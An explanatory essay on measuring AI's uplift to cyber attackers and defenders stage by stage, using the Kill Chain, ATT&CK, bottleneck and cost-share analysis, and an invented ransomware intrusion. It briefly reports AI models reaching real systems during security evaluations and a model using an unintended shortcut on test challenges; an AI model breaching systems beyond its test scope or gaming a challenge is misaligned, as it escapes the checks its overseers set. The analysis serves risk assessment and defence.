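# Estimating AI's effect on cyber intrusions stage by stage, for attackers and defenders

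## What an intrusion consists of, and what a single balance leaves out

A cyber intrusion is a break-in to the computer systems of a person or an organisation. Intruders want to get money or secrets, or to stop something from working, and few do so in one step. They study the target, find a way in, secure their access, gain more rights, spread, and only then steal, encrypt or destroy. Each of these steps is an intrusion stage. AI can now assist both attackers and defenders, though not evenly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems could support attackers at several stages, and were particularly good at some tasks, such as finding flaws in publicly available code, but weak at others. An estimate of AI's effect therefore has to start from the individual stages.

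### One intrusion from start to finish

An invented company that makes packaging machinery has 600 employees and an IT department of eight, and nobody watches its network at night. The intruders, also invented, are a crew of five who make their living from ransomware, which is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files. The crew then offers to sell the victim the key needed to use the files again.

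The crew starts with reconnaissance, gathering information about possible victims. In a few days of reading, it learns roughly what the company earns, which suppliers it pays and which of its systems face the internet. This requires little except time, and the company has almost no chance of noticing. The crew then prepares by renting servers, setting up false identities and getting its malicious software ready, again out of the company's sight.

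Initial access is the stage when the attacker first gets into the target's systems. Here, an accounts clerk believes a message that seems to come from a supplier and gives away a password. Another crew might have used an unpatched software flaw instead. This crew tried forty companies that month, and the clerk's company was one of four where someone was deceived.

At this point the crew holds one clerk's account on one machine, which is of little use by itself. Post-exploitation is everything the attacker does between initial access and the final objective, and this crew spends most of its effort there. It sets up persistence, so that it keeps its access after a restart, a password change or a partial clean-up. It needs privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights than it started with, because a clerk's account cannot switch off security software or reach the backups. It also needs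 lateral movement, spreading from the first machine to others in the same network, to get to the servers that hold the designs and the order book. Much of this is hands-on-keyboard work, in which a person issues commands inside the network, reads the output and decides what to try next. Networks differ, so the crew can't simply repeat the steps from an earlier intrusion. The company's chances also improve, because the intruders are now acting on machines it owns and can monitor.

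Impact is the stage at which access becomes money, intelligence or damage. After eleven days inside, the crew copies out several years of contracts and personnel files, disables the backups it can reach and encrypts the servers overnight. In the morning the staff find a note that demands $900,000 for the key and threatens to publish the files if the company refuses. Even now the crew has earned nothing. The company may find a backup that the crew missed, or decide not to pay. (The word has a narrower use in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. The ATT&CK Impact tactic, in the summary by the security company CyberArk, covers manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data, and theft has a heading of its own.)

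Real cases run in much the same order. A bulletin on the Akira ransomware group from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists privilege escalation, lateral movement, data theft and then encryption. The order is not fixed, though. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that some stages recur, others run in parallel, and occasionally a single flaw gives an attacker everything at once. For example, Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used web software, let attackers read other users' private information directly from the servers that held it.

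### The offence-defence balance

Much of the debate about AI and cybersecurity skips the stages of an intrusion and concerns the offence-defence balance, a single overall judgement of whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The idea comes from the study of war, where Robert Jervis proposed it in 1978 as a way to assess how likely conflict is. When a technology helps defence more than attack, each side has less reason to strike. On land, the rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's force. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines the balance as the comparative investment each side needs to win.

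Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked how AI would change this balance in cyberspace. The analysis covered nine arguments from the literature that cyber conflict favours defenders, nine that it favours attackers, and forty-eight propositions about the character of cyber conflict from a separate paper. Lohn considered how further progress in AI would affect each one, identified forty-four expected effects that differ in direction, and concluded that the question has no single answer.

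One problem is that people measure the balance differently. Some compare spending, and Lohn recalls earlier estimates of the cost of an offensive operation that differed by six orders of magnitude. Others look at damage, coercion, or inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. These measures can change in different directions. For example, a small country might attack less often and still gain influence, because its larger rival knows how many of its systems the small country could break into.

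Even with an agreed unit, a single balance would hide differences between stages. An overall finding that attackers gain slightly could combine a large gain at one stage with a loss at another. An attacker can look for flaws in open-source software at home, with as much computing power as they can afford. Inside the victim's network, the same attacker must either run a small model on the victim's own machines or pass data to and from a large model elsewhere. Either may alert the defender, who can run the most capable model their budget allows. Better AI could therefore give attackers more ways in and still leave them worse off once they are inside. Lohn adds that every stage has some tasks that face this limit and some that don't, and that the effect probably needs to be evaluated task by task. AI will hardly change some tasks, because hardware limits how fast anyone can encrypt a disk or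 copy a large file, and intruders often go slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alarms.

Two familiar maxims, that attackers need only one success and that they must get past every defence, can both be true because they apply to different stages. The crew needed one clerk, at any of forty companies, to believe one message. It then had to get through every barrier between the clerk's machine and the backups, and a slip at any of them could have exposed the crew.

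Lohn's list gives the direction of each effect but not its size. It comes from a literature review and structured brainstorming, and Lohn calls the individual assessments preliminary. It also dates from April 2025, when Lohn could still describe AI as often too unreliable for full autonomy. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, a report for the news site The Record, Martin (2026) describes how models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. That changes the size of several effects on Lohn's list, but the effects still don't all point the same way.

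### A verdict, and the stages behind it

Other experts have given an overall answer. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (June 2026), a rapid consultation by Nadya Bliss, Paul England and Giovanni Vigna, expects AI to favour attackers in the near term because their stages are easier to speed up. Finding vulnerabilities, developing exploits (ways of making use of those vulnerabilities) and social engineering (deceiving people into giving access) can readily be done in fewer steps and less time. Monitoring systems, checking alerts, coordinating a response and installing patches are harder to shorten, because they involve several teams and a careless change can break something the organisation needs. Over a longer period, the National Academies think continuous, AI-driven defence could shift the advantage to defenders, given sustained investment. *Frontier AI's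 Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) expressed a similar hope, provided there is a coordinated effort.

Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made a related argument in September 2026. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Defensive work often has no such signal, and it takes place on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage the defender feared. A person therefore has to stay in the process to weigh each action and answer for it.

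These are good reasons, but they are informed judgement, and nobody has measured the predicted effect. The National Academies themselves say that no widely accepted framework exists for evaluating AI's abilities in this field. Events up to September 2026 fit the verdict only in part. Martin writes that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the early summer, but attacks had not yet risen comparably.

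The tasks on the attackers' side of the National Academies' list (finding flaws, building exploits and deceiving people) belong mostly to the stages up to and including initial access. At the packaging company, AI help with these tasks would have made the clerk's mistake more likely, but would have had much less effect on the eleven days that followed.

### Uplift and baseline

Uplift is the change AI makes to an actor's success, speed, cost or volume, compared with the same actor without AI. The baseline is the cost, time or success rate of a stage when AI gives no meaningful help. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack. They set a baseline for each from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review before asking what AI would add.

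AI's uplift has to be measured against a baseline of what the crew achieved without it. Suppose the crew has AI write its messages, and one company in ten falls for them. The crew got into four companies out of forty without AI, which is the same rate, so AI has given it no uplift in success at this stage, though it may have saved the crew days of writing. The comparison also has to hold the companies' defenses constant. If the companies had installed AI-based mail filters in the same month, the crew's results would reflect both its own uplift and theirs, and an unchanged success rate could hide a large gain on each side.

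*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes two ways AI can help an attacker. Throughput uplift lets an attacker do more of what it already did, faster, as when the crew writes to 120 companies a month instead of forty. Capability uplift lets an attacker do what it could not do before. An example would be the crew finding a previously unknown software flaw, which can take an expert months and which nobody in the crew could have done before. Bliss said in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem* (2026) that launching a sophisticated attack used to take a pretty sophisticated attacker.

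The same tool can give throughput uplift or capability uplift, depending on whether it saves an expert an afternoon or gives a novice a new skill. An analyst has to count the two differently. Throughput uplift is naturally a ratio, such as three times as many messages. Capability uplift often starts from a baseline of zero, where no ratio exists, so the analyst has to represent it some other way, for instance as extra actors who can now attempt the attack. The models that Murray and colleagues built can do this because they estimate the number of actors separately from the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. Across the nine models, AI raised risk through all four factors, and none of them dominated. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

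Evidence on which kind of uplift AI provides goes out of date quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on fifty security challenges, and it solved eleven. They concluded that AI at that time mainly added speed and scale. Much stronger models have since replaced it. By June 2026, the National Academies were saying that sophisticated operations now required less expertise, which is capability uplift.

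### Where AI helps, and whether it matters there

Estimating by stage means working out where AI helps each side and whether those stages decide outcomes. People tend to stop after the first step, because a large uplift is impressive at any stage.

A single balance leaves out how one stage can limit the whole process. *Constraint Migration* (2026), a mathematical treatment of AI in cybersecurity, models a process as a series of stages, each with a capacity, and sets the output of the whole equal to the smallest of those capacities. Any stage with that smallest capacity is a bottleneck. Output therefore rises only if every original bottleneck improves, however much faster the other stages become.

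The crew gets into four networks a month, but its five members can carry only two of them through to a ransom demand because the hands-on-keyboard work takes so long. If AI triples the number of companies they approach and their success rate stays the same, they get into twelve networks a month but still finish only two. If AI instead halves the time they spend in each network, they finish four without approaching any more companies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* examines this second case, in which AI takes over human labour that has been holding attackers back and the number of attacks rises steeply. Defenders have bottlenecks too. Lohn observes that writing a patch has seldom been the main difficulty and that getting it installed usually takes much longer, so an AI system that only speeds up patch writing may not protect anyone sooner.

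The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of a minimum, and an analyst can't use it to find which stage is the bottleneck. It also treats all networks as alike, whereas a real crew with access to twelve can pick the two richest victims and sell its access to the other ten. A stage can also matter without being slow. It may take minutes and still be where most attempts fail, and modeling that requires probabilities instead of capacities. The second question therefore must specify an outcome, because the stages that determine how many companies the crew extorts may not be the ones that determine how much money it makes.

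## Choosing the stages to analyse

An analyst can find a bottleneck only at a stage the analysis includes. If the crew's eleven days inside the packaging company count as a single stage, the analyst can't tell whether AI shortens the spread through the network or the copying of files. Security specialists have published several standard lists of stages, and the choice of list changes what an estimate can show.

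### The Cyber Kill Chain

The best-known list comes from the US arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, borrowed the term "kill chain" from US military doctrine, which divides an attack on a target into steps and calls them a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole. Their version for intrusions has seven phases in a fixed order:

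1. Reconnaissance: choosing and studying targets.
2. Weaponisation: packing malicious software into something the attacker can send, such as a document.
3. Delivery: getting it to the target.
4. Exploitation: making it run, through a software flaw or by deceiving a user.
5. Installation: establishing persistence on the victim's machine.
6. Command and control: opening a channel back to the attacker, who can then begin hands-on-keyboard work.
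7. Actions on objectives: stealing, altering or destroying data, or moving on to other machines.

Hutchins and colleagues wrote for defenders facing well-funded groups that attack repeatedly. For each phase, the defender lists the tools that could detect the intruder, block the step or disrupt it. The attacker must complete all seven phases, so one working defence at any phase stops the attempt. In one example from Hutchins and colleagues, defenders block a delivery in December and discover a previously unknown exploit. In March the intruder returns with the same exploit and a new delivery method that gets past the old defences, but a defence at another phase still stops the attack.

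The chain suits this kind of planning and intrusions that begin with malicious software sent to a victim. It is much less useful for post-exploitation, because lateral movement shares the seventh phase with theft and destruction. Rodriguez and colleagues sorted real cases of attackers using AI by these phases, and some placements look awkward. They put help with managing a victim's directory of user accounts under command and control, and they listed analysis of the victim's security software twice, under reconnaissance and again under delivery and exploitation. Counts of AI uses per phase from such a table would therefore depend partly on how the cases were classified.

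Other gaps matter for particular attackers. Portland State University's *Adversary Models*, a set of course notes, notes that a linear sequence can't represent repeated or parallel stages, and that insiders and attackers who come in through a supplier need no delivery phase. CrowdStrike's *What is the Cyber Kill Chain?* says many specialists have added an eighth stage, monetisation, to the original seven to cover criminals who want income from the attack.

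### ATT&CK and the Unified Kill Chain

MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 to document how intruders behaved inside Windows networks, so it has always covered what happens after a break-in in more detail than the Kill Chain does. An ATT&CK tactic is a goal, such as Lateral Movement, and a technique is a way of reaching it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that tactics have no order and may not all occur in one intrusion, because an attacker's goals change along the way. A tactic can also recur.

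For years, the part of ATT&CK that covers corporate networks had fourteen tactics. Version 19, described in MITRE's *Updates* of April 2026, raised this to fifteen by splitting Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The current version, 20, came out on 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* for that month list the same fifteen tactics with 227 techniques, including new ones that involve AI. Estimates from before April 2026 therefore have one row for evasion where newer ones may have two, so an analyst has to merge or split the figures before comparing them. ATT&CK also draws mainly on public reports of intrusions, so it will usually include a new use of AI only after someone has caught an attacker doing it.

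An unordered catalogue of attack techniques doesn't show how far a failed attempt got or how long the defender had to react. Pols designed the Unified Kill Chain, which combines Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain with MITRE ATT&CK, in a Leiden University master's thesis, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*. Microsoft dates the model to 2017 and gives it eighteen stages. It suits an analyst who needs both a sequence and detail about what happens after entry.

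Analysing eighteen stages also requires an estimate for each, and good estimates take a long time to produce. Murray and colleagues, in a report for the French non-profit SaferAI, asked experts about ten factors in one ransomware model at five levels of AI ability. Each expert had to make fifty estimates and then revise them in a second round, a process that takes weeks or months. Eighteen stages at five levels would require ninety estimates, not counting those for the number of attackers or the damage.

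Murray and colleagues chose ATT&CK over the Kill Chain because its longer list of stages can describe a hobbyist's simple attack as well as a complex state operation. They rejected attack trees, which map every route through a particular network, because no single network represents a whole class of victims and data on specific networks is too sparse to fill in the branches.

### Deciding what counts as a stage

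Anyone using ATT&CK still has to decide which tactics belong in the model. Murray and colleagues include a tactic only if a failure there would stop the attack. They need this rule because their models treat every included tactic as essential, so including an optional one would make attacks look harder than they are.

At the packaging company, for example, the crew disabled the backups it could reach. Suppose it manages this in seven attempts out of ten. An analyst who makes it a required stage counts the other three as failures, though some of those victims would have paid anyway. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which includes only required steps, omits anything else that improves the attacker's chances. If the analyst left this step out and AI helped the crew find more backups, the model would leave out that gain unless the analyst added it somewhere else, such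 as in the chance that the victim pays.

When an attack can't begin without reconnaissance and preparation, Murray and colleagues set the success rate of those stages at 100 per cent and count any failures as fewer attempts. Their ransomware model separates a campaign, in which the crew gets its resources ready and scans for vulnerable systems, from an attack, which starts when the crew tries to enter a chosen system. If the crew planned to approach fifty companies but was ready for only forty, the number of attempts should be forty. Applying an 80 per cent chance of successful preparation to those forty would leave thirty-two and count the same failures twice.

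AI may still help with reconnaissance even if the figure for that stage in the finished model is 100 per cent. Faster research will appear as more attempts, and better research as a higher chance of success at later stages.

Evasion is easy to count twice, because hiding from the defender is part of nearly every other step. Suppose the crew succeeds at privilege escalation 60 per cent of the time, and every failure happens because security software catches it. If the analyst adds a separate evasion stage, also at 60 per cent, the estimated chance of success falls to 36 per cent. The error also distorts uplift. If AI raises the true figure to 90 per cent, the crew does 1.5 times as well, but the double-counted estimate rises from 36 to 81 per cent, which is 2.25 times as high. Murray and colleagues therefore leave evasion out, or set it at 100 per cent, when other stages already include it.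 The current version of ATT&CK has two evasion tactics, so an analyst who adds both as separate stages could count the same detections three times.

### Linking the techniques within a stage

Murray and colleagues divide a tactic into techniques when AI's abilities have to be measured differently for different techniques, and they keep only the techniques that are essential to the scenario. They don't divide a tactic that almost always succeeds, since the extra detail would barely change the result. They also don't divide one when nobody knows how the attacker would proceed, which is common when the attacker is a state.

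They then connect the techniques with one of three links. AND means the attacker needs all of them. OR means any one is enough and the attacker can try them all. CHOICE means any one is enough, but the attacker can try only one per attack.

Suppose that deceiving an employee works 30 per cent of the time and using an unpatched flaw works 20 per cent, and that the two are independent. AI then doubles the second figure to 40 per cent. The chance of success for the whole stage depends on the link:

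| Link | Calculation | Without AI | With AI | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Multiply the two chances | 6% | 12% | 2 times |
| OR | Add them, then subtract their product | 44% | 58% | 1.3 times |
| CHOICE, each picked half the time | Average them | 25% | 35% | 1.4 times |

Attackers may also change their habits when AI changes their odds of success, which further complicates the CHOICE row. If the crew notices that exploiting flaws now works better and exploits only flaws, its success rate rises to 40 per cent, 1.6 times the original.

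### Loops, purchases and orchestration

An analyst who draws a repeated stage only once can underestimate AI's effect. Suppose the crew has to move between machines four times to reach the servers, with an 80 per cent chance of success each time. Its chance of completing all four moves is about 41 per cent. If AI raises the chance for each move to 90 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 66 per cent, a relative gain of 60 per cent. An analyst who draws only one move would see a relative gain of 12.5 per cent.

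Murray and colleagues ask experts for one probability that covers every use of a tactic in the attack. This keeps the model small and lets experts allow for later moves being easier, since an intruder can reuse a method that has worked. But the experts have to do a difficult calculation in their heads. Attack Flow is a more explicit option for recorded intrusions. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* present its fourth version, which helps defenders link the evidence from an incident into sequences.

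The analysis can also omit stages that the attacker pays someone else to carry out. In one of Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios, a group buys stolen passwords, which replaces much of the work of getting in. A model that still includes the chance of deceiving an employee wrongly counts the seller's failed attempts against the buyer. It also misplaces AI's effect, because better deceptive messages would help the seller directly, but would help the buyer only if access became cheaper or more plentiful.

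The same thing happens in the last stages of an intrusion. Many ransomware crews rent their software from a larger group, and often leave the negotiation and money laundering to it as well. AI help with writing ransomware therefore belongs in an estimate for the larger group, although any improvement could reach all of its customers at once.

Orchestration, which means linking the steps and deciding what to do next, is harder to assign to a stage. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) found in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an analysis for the AI company Anthropic, that version 18 of ATT&CK had no entry for an AI system doing this by itself. MITRE has since added AI-enabled techniques, but a new technique may not solve the problem, because each technique describes a way to reach one goal and orchestration connects the goals. An analyst can represent orchestration more naturally as less time lost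 between stages, or as more intrusions that the same crew can run at once.

### The packaging company under two models

Suppose an AI system halves the time the crew needs to gain rights and to spread, and changes nothing else. The eleven days inside the company might divide like this:

| What the crew does | Days without AI | Days with AI | Kill Chain phase | ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
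| Secures its access | 1 | 1 | Installation | Persistence |
| Gains more rights | 3 | 1.5 | Actions on objectives | Privilege Escalation |
| Spreads to the servers | 4 | 2 | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement |
| Copies out files | 2 | 2 | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration |
| Disables backups and encrypts | 1 | 1 | Actions on objectives | Impact |

Both models give the right total, a fall from 11 days to 7.5. But an analyst using the Kill Chain would report that AI cut actions on objectives by 35 per cent, from 10 days to 6.5. That figure averages two tasks that AI halved and two that it left alone, so it holds only for this crew's mix of work. If a spy spent nine of those ten days slowly copying out an archive and one day spreading, the Kill Chain figure would imply a saving of three and a half days. The ATT&CK figures would imply only half a day, because AI halves the time spent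 spreading but does not speed up the copying.

The Kill Chain is more useful than ATT&CK at the point of entry. The crew got into four companies out of forty. Perhaps half its messages got past the mail filter, and a fifth of those persuaded someone. If AI makes the messages more convincing and that fifth rises to three-tenths, the overall rate rises from 10 to 15 per cent. An analyst using the Kill Chain can see that exploitation improved while delivery stayed the same, so the company should worry more about its staff's judgement than about its filter. An ATT&CK analyst who treats Initial Access as a single stage sees only the overall rise, and has to divide the tactic further to learn which part improved.

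Both versions leave out some of AI's effects. If an AI agent let the crew work on a second company overnight, every figure in the table could stay the same while the number of victims doubled. If AI helped the crew negotiate, the crew might collect more of the $900,000 it demanded, but neither version has a separate stage for payment.

### What developers should write down

AI developers face the same choices when they assess whether a model could help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* in February 2026. The report advises developers to set out clear kill chains (the sequences of steps an attacker must take) and to state the tools, skills and resources they assume and the kinds of attacker they have in mind. They can then look for the steps where AI help would be essential or a large advantage. The report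 adds that these bottlenecks may occur at any stage, which is a useful warning against testing only for the ability to find software flaws.

The Frontier Model Forum leaves the choice of framework open, mentioning the Cyber Kill Chain, ATT&CK and STRIDE, a scheme for sorting threats by type. But ATT&CK doesn't put its tactics in order and STRIDE has no stages, so naming either one doesn't define a sequence. Two developers could follow the advice and still produce estimates that can't be compared, because one treated evasion as a separate stage and the other didn't. To prevent that, each would also have to publish which version of ATT&CK it used, which tactics it left out and why, and how it handled steps that repeat or that an attacker can buy.

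## Finding the stages that cost attackers most

One way to rank the stages is by how much each costs the attacker. AI can save an attacker far more at a stage that uses a third of the budget than at one that uses a thirtieth. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) proposed splitting an attacker's costs by kill-chain phase where the data allow it, and Rodriguez and colleagues applied the idea to AI in 2025. Their four-step framework starts with records of real attacks and ends with a score for a particular AI model.

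### From 12,000 records to a cost score

The first step is to choose typical attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues used more than 12,000 records from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) describes these records as attempts to use AI in attacks, so they include failures. Part of the evidence was about skilled groups, usually state-backed, from more than twenty countries that used Google's Gemini models. Rodriguez and colleagues also consulted outside experts, incident databases and security companies' reports.

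From all this they drew seven typical attack chains. They include phishing (deceiving people with false messages), malicious software, denial of service (flooding a website or network until it stops working) and zero-day attacks, which use a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. They chose attacks that are common, that do serious harm and that AI seemed likely to help with. Because of that last criterion, the sample leans towards attacks that AI would probably make much easier, so it can't be used to estimate how much of all cybercrime AI makes easier.

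In the second step, the bottleneck analysis, the analyst considers how much time, human labour and specialised knowledge each stage of a chain requires, and how difficult the stage makes it to repeat the attack on many targets. A stage deserves its own test if these demands are high and AI could reduce them sharply.

The third step is to build those tests. Ideally, each one measures how long the task takes with and without AI, how often it succeeds, how much skill the user still needs, and whether the AI can do the same thing against many targets.

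In the last step, the analyst combines the results into a "cost differential score", which measures how much the model lowers the cost of attacks overall. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest weighting the chains by how common or how critical they are, and this choice can change the score a lot. Suppose a model halves the cost of phishing but does not change the cost of zero-day attacks. The average saving is 25 per cent if the two are weighted equally. It rises to 45 per cent if phishing gets nine-tenths of the weight because it is so common, and falls to 5 per cent if zero-day attacks get nine-tenths because they are so damaging.

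### Pricing thirteen famous attacks

To check which stages cost attackers most, Rodriguez and colleagues recruited ten of Google's offensive security specialists, who attack systems to test them. They picked thirteen attacks from 2010 onwards that did great harm or could have. The list includes Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the WannaCry ransomware of 2017, the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, and large thefts of data from Equifax and Marriott. It also includes SolarWinds, a spying operation discovered in 2020 in which intruders hid malicious code in an update to widely used software.

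Each specialist read detailed accounts of two attacks, covering what the attackers did in each of the seven Kill Chain phases. They then estimated how many days a security expert of median skill at Google would need to repeat each phase without AI, and the direct expenses, such as hardware. They gave ranges, rated their own confidence, and also estimated the minimum a sophisticated attacker would need. Two specialists assessed each of seven attacks, read each other's reasoning, and could revise their figures. For each of the other six attacks, one specialist made the estimates and a second commented anonymously.

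Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 a year. They called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10 per cent of an attack's total cost, even if attempts rarely failed there.

| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
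| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

At that salary, weaponisation averages about five months of one expert's work, and installation averages less than a week. The bottlenecks were spread more evenly over the phases in the big data thefts than in the other attacks.

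### What the averages average

The percentages in the column of shares appear to be averages over all thirteen attacks, since they add up to almost exactly 100. Rodriguez and colleagues introduce the results for weaponisation and reconnaissance as averages over only the attacks where those phases were bottlenecks. But a phase is a bottleneck only if it takes 10 per cent or more, so an average over bottlenecks could not fall below 10, and four of the seven shares do.

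Weaponisation averaged 35.9 per cent of the cost of the thirteen attacks, which makes a total of about 467 percentage points. Its share was below 10 per cent in each of the four attacks where it was not a bottleneck, so it must have averaged between 47 and 52 per cent in the other nine. The sample may not include any attack in which weaponisation took about a third of the cost.

SolarWinds distorts the figures for actions on objectives. Without that attack, the phase's average share falls from 17.6 to 11 per cent and its average cost from $525,000 to $16,500. The two average shares imply that the specialists assigned about 97 per cent of SolarWinds' cost to this phase (13 times 17.6, minus 12 times 11). Excluding SolarWinds would also raise weaponisation's average share to about 39 per cent.

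Weaponisation accounts for the largest average share of an attack's cost, but actions on objectives has the highest average cost in dollars, more than twice that of weaponisation. The rankings differ because an average of shares counts every attack equally, whatever its size, while an average of dollars mostly reflects the largest attack. The shares are therefore the better guide to how a typical operation divides its effort. For an analyst worried about another attack like SolarWinds, the figures for SolarWinds itself are more useful.

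### What a cheaper stage saves

The shares make it possible to calculate what AI saves an attacker overall. Take the cost of the whole attack as 1, and let *s* be one stage's share of it. If AI makes that stage *k* times cheaper, the stage now costs *s*/*k* and everything else still costs 1 − *s*, so the new total is

1 − *s* + *s*/*k*

Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when one part of it speeds up.

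For weaponisation, *s* is 0.359. If AI makes it ten times cheaper, the new total is 0.641 + 0.036, or about 0.677, a saving of 32 per cent. If AI makes it free, the saving is 36 per cent, the maximum for this stage. Most of the gain comes early, since halving the cost of weaponisation saves 18 per cent, whereas going from ten times cheaper to free adds less than four percentage points.

The same tenfold improvement in installation saves about 3 per cent, so an AI system could be very good at establishing persistence and still barely reduce the attacker's costs.

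When one stage gets cheaper, the others make up a larger share of the total cost. After the tenfold cut in weaponisation, reconnaissance costs the same as before, but its share rises from 19 to about 28 per cent. Exploitation rises to 15 per cent and delivery to 12, which makes both bottlenecks by the 10 per cent rule, though neither has become harder. Weaponisation drops to 5 per cent and is no longer a bottleneck. A list of bottlenecks therefore goes out of date as AI improves, and an analyst should recalculate the shares before deciding what to test next.

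If AI improves several stages, the new total is the sum of each stage's share divided by its own *k*. Making both weaponisation and reconnaissance ten times cheaper roughly halves the cost of the attack. A 90 per cent cut would take a tenfold improvement at every stage, or larger improvements at some stages to make up for smaller ones at others.

Attackers can also spend a saving on more attacks. If money is what limits them, cutting the total cost of an attack to 0.677 of its original level lets the same budget pay for about 1.48 times as many attacks. The ransomware crew in the earlier example was limited by the time its members spent inside each network, and cheaper malicious software would not have given them more time.

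These figures treat each attack separately, so they overstate weaponisation's share of the cost when attackers reuse malicious software, as they often can. If the tools from the average attack are used on ten victims, only a tenth of their cost counts towards each one, and weaponisation's share of the cost per victim falls from 36 to about 5 per cent. AI that makes the tools ten times cheaper then cuts the cost per victim by around 5 per cent instead of 32. A spy agency that builds a tool for a single target therefore benefits much more than a criminal group that attacks a new company every week.

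The 32 per cent saving is an average across the thirteen attacks, and the savings vary widely. The nine attacks where weaponisation was a bottleneck would have become about 45 per cent cheaper on average, and the other four less than 9 per cent cheaper. For SolarWinds, the saving would have been at most about 3 per cent.

### The fifty challenges, and what came after

The value of *k* in the formula has to come from tests. Rodriguez and colleagues commissioned fifty challenges from outside organisations and avoided published ones, which a model might have seen in training. In each challenge, the model had thirty commands to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system. Some challenges involved a single software flaw, some required the model to avoid detection, and some were set in small networks. They ranged from trivial to hard.

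Gemini 2.0 Flash had eleven successes, with a success rate of 40 per cent on operational security (staying hidden) but only 6.25 per cent on exploiting vulnerabilities. The lower rate is equivalent to one success in sixteen, so one more might have doubled it. Still, the model did worst at work close to the phase the survey had found most expensive. Flynn and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that the models of the time were unlikely, on their own, to give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

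By July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved six of the twelve hardest challenges, which Google rates at the level of an experienced professional, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, had solved eleven of the twelve by November, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It used an unintended shortcut on two of the eleven, but the company's experts thought it could probably have solved them without it. Google DeepMind had also prepared thirteen still harder challenges, each a complete attack in several stages, and Gemini 3 Pro could not finish any of them.

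Other testers saw the same rise. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that models began to complete cyber tasks at expert level in 2025, up from apprentice level two years earlier. By July 2026 models were outgrowing the tests, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported. In October Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.2 per cent on SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark for work on software vulnerabilities, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026). Google has so far given access only to vetted defenders. The tasks differ from those in the 2025 test, so the two scores can't be used to calculate a rate of progress, but the 6.25 per cent from 2025 is out of date as an estimate of what AI can do.

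AI companies have changed their danger levels to match. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" level for a model that can, without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected real systems, or one that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI rated its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" instead. A model that met the first half of the definition would make much of weaponisation nearly free for whoever controlled it. The second half covers the whole chain, so the saving from a model that met it would no longer be limited to 36 per cent.

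### From a test score to a cost

The share of challenges a model solves, such as eleven out of twelve, does not measure how much it reduces an attacker's costs. One reason is that Google DeepMind gives a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts the challenge as solved if one attempt succeeds. That is a sensible way to find out whether a model can do something at all, but an attacker's costs depend heavily on whether the model succeeds every time or once in 200. On the attacker's own computers, 199 failures may waste only some computing time, but inside a victim's network, any one of them might set off an alarm.

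For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind added an estimate that is easier to use. It reviewed more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous fifteen years with one or two experts for each, who estimated the cost of every phase and how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate. If AI takes over a fraction *a* of a stage that makes up a share *s* of an attack's cost, and the rest of the stage costs the same as before, the attack's cost falls by *s* times *a*. Automating 60 per cent of weaponisation would cut the cost of the average attack by about 22 per cent, equivalent to dividing that stage's cost by a *k* of 2.5.

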